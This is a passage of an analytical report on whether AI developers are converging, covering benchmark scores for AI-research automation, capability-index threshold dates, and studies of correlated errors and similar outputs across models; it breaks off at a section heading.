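| Anthropic | 23.2 (Opus 4.6) | 37.2 (Opus 4.8) | 30.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| Z.ai | 13.9 (GLM-5) | 34.3 (GLM-5.2) | – |
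| OpenAI | 21.4 (GPT-5.2) | 28.4 (GPT-5.5) | 36.5 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 21.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 21.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | – |
| Moonshot AI | 10.3 (Kimi K2.5) | – | 30.3 (Kimi K3) |
| xAI | – | – | 19.9 (Grok 4.5) |
| Official models | 51.1 | – | 44.8 |

Anthropic's and Z.ai's scores both jumped between March and June, by 14 and 20 points respectively, which cut the gap between them from 9.3 points to 2.9. That gap is only slightly larger than the variation between runs in March, when the best agents' scores differed by one to two and a half points. Google's June score is identical to its March one, so Z.ai probably copied it from the paper.

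In November, Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 were half a point apart on average, but their results on individual benchmarks differed widely. On HumanEval, the models that Kimi trained scored 59% and those that Opus trained scored 29%. On BFCL, Opus reached 47% and Kimi scored zero, the same as the untrained model, so Kimi's run may have failed or the judge may have disqualified it. The near tie depended on that one result. With 47% on BFCL, Kimi would have averaged 33.8. With the 93.5% that GPT-5.6 Sol's run achieved, it would have averaged 37.3 and come first.

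The newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, have no PostTrainBench scores here, although Surge AI's *DAYJOB* already ranks them on office work.

#### Who is aiming at it

Researchers have begun to train models for PostTrainBench much as developers train them for mathematics contests. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores on the benchmark by changing the harness, for example by organising the agent's search for data or splitting its work into fixed stages. RSI-Dojo instead generates practice tasks in post-training, so that a model can learn the skill rather than depend on the harness. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

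If such practice works, any developer could use it, and several might gain at once. But these research papers don't show that a large developer has trained for the test. PostTrainBench is at most becoming a common target. It is one of 19 rows of scores on Z.ai's card, and three of the eight models there have no score on it. OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3 and the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, none of which measures AI research.

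### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent research organisation, measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gave GPT-5 a time horizon of 214 minutes, the task length at which it was estimated to succeed half the time. That figure was useful for comparing it with other models of its day. By May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR can't tell at what length it would start to fail half of them. If two developers' best models were both above 16 hours, one could be far ahead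 of the other and the test might not show it.

### Measures that only their makers can use

Anthropic and OpenAI also measure AI research inside their own companies. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In a narrower test, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small language model, and Claude has to make the code run faster. The result is a multiple of the original speed, such as two or ten times, so it depends partly on how slow the original code was.

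Also in September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in.

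Nobody can convert one of these measures into another. Suppose company A's model leads a quarter of A's research, all of it in jobs of an hour or two. Company B's model can handle jobs of several days but leads only 5% of B's research. A is ahead on Anthropic's measure, and B is ahead on OpenAI's. The share also depends on what work a company chooses to do. If Anthropic started many routine experiments that suited Claude, its index could rise without any change in the model.

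Even at face value, 26% is a limited advantage. If the index counted hours that people would otherwise have worked, and Claude did its share instantly, the remaining 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The true effect could be smaller because people have to supervise Claude, or larger if Claude also does experiments that nobody would have had time for.

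Rival developers may also want to build an automated researcher, but they can't prepare for Anthropic's index as they can for AIME, or find out how their models would score on it, because its tasks are Anthropic's own projects. It is therefore much clearer that developers share the goal of automating AI research than that they share a test for it.

Developers may also have less reason to advertise their models' skill at AI research than other skills. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists machine-learning research among four areas in which future models could pose severe risks, which also include cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A high score on research is good news for a company's engineers but a warning to its safety staff, and publishing it could lead people to question whether the company should release the model.

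### Whether developers will arrive together

Developers may reach strong AI research capabilities at nearly the same time because AI research relies heavily on programming, which they already train hard for, and the skill seems to carry over. The five models with PostTrainBench scores on Z.ai's card rank in the same order on FrontierSWE, a test of long engineering projects. Their order is different on AIME 2026, where Opus 4.8 is only fourth, but all five score above 95%, so that test barely separates them. Five models, chosen by Z.ai and including two of its own, are weak evidence. Still, the matching order on PostTrainBench and FrontierSWE is what one would expect if post-training and long coding projects draw on the same abilities.

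Published tools could further help developers who are behind. TopCoder contestants wrote better programs when they could read each other's code, and the harnesses built for PostTrainBench are public too. Shared tools may also lead to similar research. In the March tests, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. Only agents based on Claude added reinforcement learning, and they did so rarely, except for Sonnet 4.6, which used it in a third of its tasks. But the agents had only ten hours on one chip, which leaves little room for more elaborate methods, so the time limit may explain the uniformity better than the agents' preferences do.

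#### Why a close score may mislead

PostTrainBench gives every agent the same hardware, a single chip. This makes it a fair test of agents but a poor forecast of a race between companies, because a richer developer can run far more experiments with an equally good agent. Z.ai earned $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, and that is little money for matching the largest developers' experiments.

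Other tests also put Z.ai further behind than PostTrainBench does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* noted that it beat Opus 4.7 on PostTrainBench. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi found that the model did worse the harder a benchmark was to target, though he thought the effect was moderate. By these accounts, a developer can be close to its competitors on well-known tests and still have a weaker model for work that no test resembles.

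The near-tie in June didn't involve Anthropic's best model either. Business Standard describes Claude Mythos as the top of Anthropic's range and gives it 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Z.ai's card lists Opus 4.8 at 69.2% and GLM-5.2 at 62.1%. OpenAI later found that benchmark faulty, but the 11-point difference between two Anthropic models shows that judging a developer by whichever model a table includes can be misleading. Neither source gives a PostTrainBench score for Mythos. A company's researchers may also use a model for some time before anyone outside can test it.

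Internal tools could hide a lead in the same way. In the March results, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's own coding program and 7.7% in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. That 12-point difference is larger than the gap between most of the developers. Anyone can use OpenAI's coding program, but a company could build a better one for its own researchers and never release it. The size of such an advantage varies, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored about the same in both kinds of program.

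*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark that the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 2 November, covers 11 kinds of professional work. The best model scores only 12% overall. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first, with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon in the same range. But the overall ranking does not show that Astra has a clear lead in the part on recursive self-improvement.

Nobody could have trained for GDPx itself before it came out, so Astra's lead is harder to dismiss as preparation for the test. But SemiAnalysis built it with 14 data partners, and if some of them also sell practice environments to developers, a few models may have seen similar tasks. One new benchmark can't settle whether OpenAI is ahead in AI research. Outsiders would learn more by giving each developer's internal agents the same unpublished research problems in the same week, once with equal computing power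 and once with as much as the company would normally use. The first run would compare the agents, and the second would show how much a richer company's extra chips add.

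## Scores across many developers: levels, profiles and timing

Two developers can tie on one test by luck or through a convenient choice of models, so it helps to look at many developers over a long period. Raman and colleagues, for their theory of competition, used Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They kept the eight of Arena's 28 question categories that it has offered since 2024: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

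### Separating profile from level

A high rating in mathematics may only mean that a model is good at everything, or that ratings in mathematics run high. To remove both effects, Raman and colleagues take each developer's highest-rated model at a given date and fit this equation:

θᵢₖ = δ + ηᵢ + γₖ + *r*ᵢₖ

- θᵢₖ is developer *i*'s rating in category *k*, and δ is the average of all the ratings.
- ηᵢ is how far developer *i* stands above or below that average overall.
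- γₖ is how far ratings in category *k* stand above or below it.
- *r*ᵢₖ is the remainder, which shows whether the developer is better in the category than the other terms predict.

Suppose that developer A has ratings of 1,520 in mathematics and 1,480 in writing, and developer B has 1,460 and 1,440. The average of the four ratings is 1,475. B's average is 25 points below that, and the average writing rating is 15 points below it, so the equation predicts 1,435 for B in writing. B's writing rating is 1,440, so the remainder is +5; in mathematics it is −5. Writing is therefore B's relative strength, even though B's mathematics rating is higher.

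Raman and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between developers' remainders. It averaged −0.048, compared with −0.051 when they shuffled the remainders among developers at random. They interpreted this as little evidence of a common capability profile.

The method largely determines that average. The term γₖ absorbs whatever all developers have in common, so the remainders in each category must add up to zero. If *n* developers have remainders of similar size, their average similarity has to be about −1/(*n* − 1), which is −0.05 for 21 developers. It would be the same if the original profiles were almost identical, so the average can't detect a monoculture.

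The size of the remainders shows how much developers' profiles differ, because the remainders would all shrink towards zero if every developer had the same profile. Raman and colleagues found that the remainders first grew and then shrank, both for the 14 developers present in every quarter and for the full set. The fall means that developers have become less specialised in these categories, though they still have some specialities.

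Some developers' relative strengths and weaknesses last. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 had a remainder with the same sign in every quarter. For example, Cohere was always relatively strong in creative writing, and Anthropic was always relatively weak in English. If signs changed at random over 11 quarters, about one combination in a thousand would keep the same sign throughout. That estimate is too low because successive quarters often involve the same model, but 29 is still far more than chance would produce.

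Some developers also have similar profiles. Google and Meta are relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and weak in coding and mathematics, while IBM and Microsoft are nearly the reverse. OpenAI and Anthropic are both relatively strong in following instructions and handling longer queries. The categories are coarse, though, because "English" and "longer query" describe the question more than the skill it needs, and a single English question about code may count in several categories.

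### Catching up or returning to normal

Raman and colleagues also tested whether developers improve most where they are behind. They studied 106 times when one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. For each category, they compared the new model's improvement over the old one with the old model's gap to its best rival, adjusting for the developer's usual progress in that category and for changes in the category that quarter. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

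One possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a developer's old and new models both have a true score of 1,400 points and the rival's is 1,450. If unlucky votes put the old model at 1,390, the gap looks like 60 points and the new model seems to improve by 10, whereas if lucky votes put the old model at 1,410, the gap looks like 40 and the new model seems to get worse by 10. Larger gaps would then be followed by larger apparent improvements, even though the new model is no better than the old one.

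Arena publishes the sampling variance of each rating, which allows a correction. Leaving out an adjustment for the number of terms in the equation, it is:

β = (*C* − *v*ₒ) / (*V* − *v*ₒ − *v*ᵣ)

Here β is the extra improvement per point of gap, *C* is the covariance of the measured gap and the measured improvement, and *V* is the variance of the measured gap. *v*ₒ and *v*ᵣ are the average sampling variances of the old model's and the rival's ratings. The correction lowers β only from 0.487 to 0.480.

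As a further check, the researchers split 116,257 Arena contests into random halves and rated the models separately in each. Any apparent improvement from one half to the other is luck, and it produced a slope of only 0.099. Although the contests came from four months of 2025 and covered three of the eight categories, the effect of luck in the voting seems far too small to explain the result.

However, the correction doesn't remove regression to the mean in real strengths. A training run may leave a model worse at writing than its developer's models usually are, and the next model will probably be closer to normal even if nobody has worked on writing. When Raman and colleagues also allowed for each release's overall improvement, a category 10 points further behind gained about 9.5 points more. That is roughly what would happen if each release's relative strengths varied randomly around the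 developer's usual profile, independently of the previous release. The usual profile is estimated from about nine releases per developer, which makes the return to it look faster than it is.

The researchers then separated the old model's weakness from the rival's strength. A stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (estimate −0.078, standard error 0.116). If developers were racing to match one another in each category, a rival's advance in coding should lead them to put more effort into coding. The data show no sign of this, though a small effect, or one that takes longer than a single release, remains possible.

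Raman and colleagues say their results don't show that evaluation causes any of these patterns, because competition and model development change together. The catch-up result is consistent with their contest, but also with developers ignoring Arena and fixing whatever their own customers complained about.

### A crowded ranking and a less crowded index

Performance levels have moved closer together on Arena. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, the gap to the twentieth by 61%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. Some narrowing is automatic when a ranking gets longer, because more models compete for the top ten places. But the number of developers within 100 Elo points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so a few companies releasing many versions can't explain all of the narrowing. A model 100 points behind another wins about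 36 of every 100 contests against it.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, however, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the gap between the leader and the tenth-best model widened from 4.0 points at the end of July 2024 to 5.4 points in mid-August 2026, according to the index's table of 1 September 2026. The gap between the leader and the twentieth-best model narrowed from 8.9 points to 7.4 over the same period. Five developers had a model in the top ten at the end of July 2024. By September 2026, Epoch AI's list of the ten best contained only models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

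Ranking developers by their best model shows more clearly that followers have fallen further behind in points while staying about as far behind in time. The fifth-placed developer trailed the first by 2.8 points in July 2024 and by 6.1 in August 2026. The best score on the index rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived and by 14 points a year afterwards. Dividing each gap by the yearly rise for its period gives a delay of nearly six months in 2024 and a little over five in 2026.

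Arena may look more crowded partly because many of its visitors ask questions that all the best models now answer well, so voters can't tell those models apart. This may also explain part of the decline in specialisation. Harder benchmarks can still separate the models.

Raman and colleagues used traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, to measure how customers spread their use across developers. They calculated the "effective number" of developers, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared market shares. Four developers with a quarter of the traffic each count as 4, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as only 1.9. The effective number rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Customers may be spreading out because models have different strengths, or because the models are so alike that customers choose on price. The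 traffic figures are consistent with both explanations.

### One ability or many

One general ability behind most scores would also make developers rise together. Epoch AI looked for signs of one by comparing the order in which 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means the same order. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. (A later passage on the same page swaps the last two figures, evidently by mistake.)

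Math scores therefore predict coding scores almost as well as one coding test predicts another. But Epoch AI warns that for some pairs of benchmarks, as few as five models have scores on both, and that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

Release dates can produce a high correlation between two tests even when the tests rank contemporary models differently. Suppose that two models come out in each of three years, and that each model scores higher on both a mathematics test and a coding test than every model from earlier years. Within each year, the two tests rank the new models in opposite orders. The rank correlation between the tests over all six models is still 0.83. Correlations like Epoch AI's are therefore weak evidence about whether this year's leading developers have the same strengths.

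Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for differences between models that the general pattern doesn't explain. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then the combination that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The first combination accounts for about half the variation. All the weights shown for it are positive and fairly similar, so a model that scores high on it does well on almost every benchmark.

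The second is only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weight to tests in which an agent operates a computer or does office work, and negative weight to vision tests and FrontierMath's hardest problems. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI.

On Arena, however, OpenAI and Anthropic fall into the same group. The two results are compatible because Arena's text categories don't cover computer use or moving images. Whether two developers look alike depends on which skills the comparison covers. The second combination could also exaggerate how similar the Claude models are to each other, because Epoch AI filled in each model's missing scores using the five models most similar to it.

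#### Rising together without a common target

A general ability that grows smoothly can still produce sudden gains on individual tests. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark, which gives the score to expect at each value of the index. Suppose that the curve for some test is:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−(*E* − 150)/2))

where *E* is a model's value on the index. A model at 146 would score 12% and one at 154 would score 88%. At 14 points a year, a developer would cover that distance in about seven months. A rival 4 points behind would start the same climb three and a half months later, while the first was still climbing. Outsiders would see two developers make enormous gains in the same season, though neither had prepared for the test or changed its pace.

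Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why scores on different tasks rise together, and benchmark scores look much the same under either one. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it gets better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the skills and developers pay for each one.

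In the deep world, a common underlying ability could explain why scores in mathematics and coding rise in the same years, even if developers weren't pursuing the same targets. In the contingent world, these scores would rise together only because developers had similar priorities, which could come from customers as easily as from benchmarks.

Epoch AI sees the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests the contingent world, though that training may carry over well to other tasks. A better test would be a new benchmark of something unusual. In the deep world, models' scores on it should follow the general pattern. But nobody outside the companies knows what would be unusual for a model,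 because the training data are secret.

### Dating a jump

An index lets us date each developer's progress by noting when it first released a model above a chosen threshold. The table gives these dates for thresholds of 150 and 155 points, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026. The latest models in the data came out on 13 August. The last column shows how far each developer's first model above 155 exceeded its previous best score.

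| Developer | Reached 150 | Days after OpenAI | Reached 155 | Days after OpenAI | Gain at 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 7 Aug 2025 | 0 | 11 Dec 2025 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Google | 18 Nov 2025 | 103 | 13 Aug 2026 | 245 | 2.5 |
| Anthropic | 5 Feb 2026 | 182 | 16 Apr 2026 | 126 | 1.0 |
| xAI | 17 Feb 2026 | 194 | 12 Aug 2026 | 244 | 2.3 |
| Z.ai | 7 Apr 2026 | 243 | – | – | – |
| Meta | 8 Apr 2026 | 244 | 5 Aug 2026 | 237 | 0.8 |
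| Moonshot AI | 20 Apr 2026 | 256 | 16 July 2026 | 217 | 6.3 |
| Alibaba | 19 May 2026 | 285 | 2 Aug 2026 | 234 | 2.9 |
| Thinking Machines, a start-up | 15 July 2026 | 342 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 31 July 2026 | 358 | 13 Aug 2026 | 245 | 0.8 |

Ten developers reached a score of 150 over almost a year. Six reached 155 within 28 days, five of them within 11 days, so the arrivals at 155 look like a clear case of a synchronised jump.

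Most of it isn't a jump at all. On 9 July, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba were already within 1.5 points of the line, a distance that the leading edge of the field covers in less than six weeks. Meta and DeepSeek crossed with gains of 0.8 points, much less than the uncertainty in their scores. Nor had most of the six sped up. Between passing 150 and passing 155, Google had improved at about 5.5 points a year, Meta and xAI at about 8, and Alibaba at 14. Moonshot AI was the exception, with a gain of 6.3 points in 87 days. (DeepSeek's two dates are too close together to give a meaningful rate.)

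Frequent releases can make developers with similar ability cross a benchmark threshold within weeks of each other. Suppose six developers have identical underlying ability, improve smoothly, and each release a model every 60 days on unrelated schedules. After their ability passes a threshold, each developer's next release will show it, at a random point in the next 60 days. On average, the first and last of these six releases will be only 43 days apart. So a cluster of crossings can be evidence that several developers were at a similar level without being evidence that anything happened to them that month.

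Small differences in score can also move threshold dates by months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.97 in November 2025, and falling 0.03 points short of 150 delayed the company's date for that threshold by 73 days. Claude Opus 4.6 then missed 155 by 0.02 points, which delayed the company's date for 155 by 70 days.

Epoch AI's revisions can change how far apart developers appear to reach the same score. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported its finding about GPT-4's long lead in July, using an edition that places OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro just below 155 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 just above it. In that edition, OpenAI and Anthropic both reach 155 on 5 February 2026, and Google follows two weeks later. In the later edition, the three developers reach that score over a span of eight months.

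A fair test would compare the real crossings with those expected if developers' release schedules were independent. Researchers could keep each developer's own rate of progress and number of releases, shuffle the release dates thousands of times, and count how often six developers cross a threshold within 28 days. They would have to repeat this at every threshold, because trying enough thresholds will turn up a striking cluster. They should also look for several developers rising above their own earlier trends at the same time, which smooth progress can't explain.

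#### A better candidate

The months after OpenAI's o1 come closer to passing such a test. These are the first gains of more than 6 points that seven developers made from September 2024 onwards, again from Epoch AI's September table:

| Developer | Model | Released | Gain over previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 Sept 2024 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 Dec 2024 | 8.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | 7.5 |
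| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 8.4 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 9 Apr 2025 | 8.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B | 28 Apr 2025 | 6.3 |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 6.6 |

Each gain is more than a year's progress at the old rate of 6 points a year, and six of OpenAI's rivals made theirs within 132 days. The differences between editions of the index are too small to explain these gains. The obvious shared cause is training models to reason. As with the AIME scores that followed o1, though, we can't tell from the timing how much came from this method and how much from developers targeting the same benchmarks.

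The dates don't perfectly match the arrival of reasoning models either. DeepSeek's V3 was not a reasoning model, though R1 followed within a month and added another 6.6 points. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, five months before o1 came out. It describes the match with reasoning models as rough and mentions a similar acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024.

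The index also averages dozens of benchmarks across different skills, so it might barely move if several developers improved sharply in one skill, such as coding, at the same time. Smooth progress on the index therefore doesn't rule out synchronised jumps in individual skills.

### Leaders and followers

GPT-4 held first place on the index for about a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it from GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median stay in first place has been about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

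That makes competition between developers look more volatile than it is. In Epoch AI's September table, 16 models took first place after Claude 3 Opus, but eight of them were OpenAI models replacing another OpenAI model. OpenAI held the lead for 216 days from April to November 2025, and for another 180 days from December to the following June. Some margins were also tiny. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year, by 0.3 points, when each score was uncertain by several points.

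Companies that release models for anyone to download usually trail the leading developers. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, give an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since January 2026. In October 2025, they had put the lag at three months. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would correspond to a lag of nearly seven months, so one average can't simply be converted into the other.

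Moonshot AI's downloadable Kimi K2.6 shows how a lag in time can differ from a gap in points. It scored 151.0 in April 2026, five months after a closed model had first passed that score. It was 7.6 points behind the leader on the day of its release and 10.7 points behind three days later, when OpenAI released a new model. The leader's next release can widen the gap in points overnight, but it doesn't change the date on which a follower matched an older model.

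Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. A lag that persists for years suggests that the followers are repeating the leaders' progress after a delay. They could be copying published methods, trying to match the leaders' published scores, or waiting for enough chips, but the length of the lag doesn't indicate which.

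The median rival among OpenAI's nine reached each of the two thresholds in the table 244 days after OpenAI, counting those that had not yet reached 155 as the last to arrive. August 2026 looked dramatic because more rivals arrived close to that median.

### When a model was ready

All these dates are release dates, and a company may have had the model for months before then. OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December 2024 but released it 117 days later, on 16 April 2025. By release date, Google took first place from OpenAI on 31 March with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost it 16 days later. By announcement date, OpenAI never lost the lead, because it had shown a better model 101 days before Google's came out. The released version of o3 may have differed from the one presented, so the actual timing could fall between these two accounts.

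Epoch AI's data likewise list 19 February 2025 as the publication date of xAI's Grok-3 mini and 9 April as its release date. That seven-week difference for one developer matters when a supposed jump lasts 19 weeks. The date training ended would be a better measure than either, but companies seldom disclose it.

Companies may also use models internally that they haven't announced. METR assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026, partly with Anthropic's own version of the index. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated a higher trend than Anthropic had published, mainly because METR included newer unreleased models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure. If other developers also have unreleased models, two companies could release equally good models in the same week while one was already using a much stronger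 one internally.

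## Whether models and research directions are becoming alike

Two developers' models can have the same score in every skill and still fail on different questions. If each solves 60 of 100 mathematics problems, they may have missed the same 40 or two entirely different sets of 40. Researchers therefore compare models' answers one question at a time to see how alike the models are.

### The same wrong answers

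*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, and 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Both leaderboards use versions of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. They excluded right answers because two good models agree on many of those however different they are.

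| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Actual agreement | 60% | 42.3% |
| Agreement beyond chance | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The last row is not in the paper. It comes from a standard correction for chance:

agreement beyond chance = (actual − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected agreement rate is 0 when models agree only as often as they would by choosing at random, and 1 when they always agree. For HELM, it is (0.60 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.40. Random agreement is much rarer on the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, but the corrected rates for the two are close.

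Some pairs were far more alike than this. Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the roughly 3,100 questions both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models.

On Hugging Face, two models from the same company agreed on errors 6.6 percentage points more often, other things being equal, and two with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones, while having the same maker added only 2.2 points. (On Hugging Face, the same difference in accuracy added only 5 points.)

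Kim and colleagues conclude that newer models may be converging, since newer models tend to be more accurate. But a faulty answer key could produce the same pattern. If the official answer to a question is wrong, the best models will all give the correct answer, and the scoring program will count it as a shared mistake.

### What to expect from independent models

Random choice is also a very low baseline for agreement. Suppose each question has three wrong options, one of them a common misconception, and that models that answer wrongly choose the misconception 70% of the time and the other two 20% and 10%. Two models with nothing else in common would then give the same wrong answer on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of the questions they both miss. Against that baseline, HELM's 60% gives an agreement beyond chance of only 0.13.

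The same problem affects a hiring simulation in the study by Kim and colleagues. They had 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen AI model, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have got no interview. But all the employers had the same job description, so 20 human recruiters would probably have turned down many of the same people too.

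Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, investigated how much the verdict depends on the baseline. (Nikhil Garg worked on both studies. Here "monoculture" means that models agree too often, which is different from having similar capability profiles.) Their baseline comes from the theory of school testing:

probability that model *j* gets item *i* right = Φ(*a*ᵢθⱼ + *d*ᵢ)

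- θⱼ is the model's ability.
- *d*ᵢ is how easy the item is.
- *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones.
- Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, so the formula can also account for how tempting a particular wrong option is. They then measured whether two models agreed more than the formula predicts. When they left out *d*ᵢ and assumed that all items were equally easy, most models on both leaderboards seemed to agree far more often than predicted. With *d*ᵢ included, most of that excess disappeared, and some pairs agreed slightly less often than predicted.

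The models still may not be independent, because the formula can make a group of nearly identical models look independent when the sample has no different models to compare them with. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess agreement, although those models probably share much of their design and training. The excess appeared only as the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in a sample fails a question, the formula attributes the failures to the question's difficulty and doesn't count them as excess agreement.

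Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide on grounds other than the data which kinds of agreement to expect. For HELM, they leave the question open. On Hugging Face, they found two clusters of models that corresponded more closely to who had built the models than to strengths in particular subjects, and they took this as a sign of real excess similarity. They suggest that Hugging Face shows more because its models are more varied, whereas HELM has only closed ones. They are mistaken about HELM, which includes Meta's downloadable Llama models.

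### Similar answers to open questions

Good models give similar answers to exam questions because those questions have a right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied requests that have no right answer, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They gave 100 such requests, based on real users' chats, to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They then used a program to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists by cosine similarity.

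The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two models produced identical mottos for a self-help page, but Alibaba had made both.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that a similarity of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds. Jiang and colleagues give answers to unrelated requests as a reference point, and these score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as likening time to a river or to a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. By that standard, the least similar models in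 the original study were about as alike as two answers that express different ideas, and the most similar scored only about 0.1 higher.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some of the effect remains. In one of the original tests, 61.2% of pairs of answers scored above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of their different-idea pairs. However, both answers in each of the original pairs came from the same model, so the 61.2% figure shows that models repeat themselves but is much weaker evidence about whether rival developers' models sound alike.

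Both studies lack a comparison with people. In the newer study, 80.5% of 750 answers from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models compared time to a river, but people have made that comparison since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online and gave up because they suspected that AI had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people in 2025 and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's. This finding supports the idea of a hivemind better than any similarity score without a human baseline.

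The models can also give more varied answers when prompted differently. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for a metaphor in the style of a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of different ideas hardly changed, so the request mostly shifted models towards other ideas they already produced.

### Where the similarity comes from

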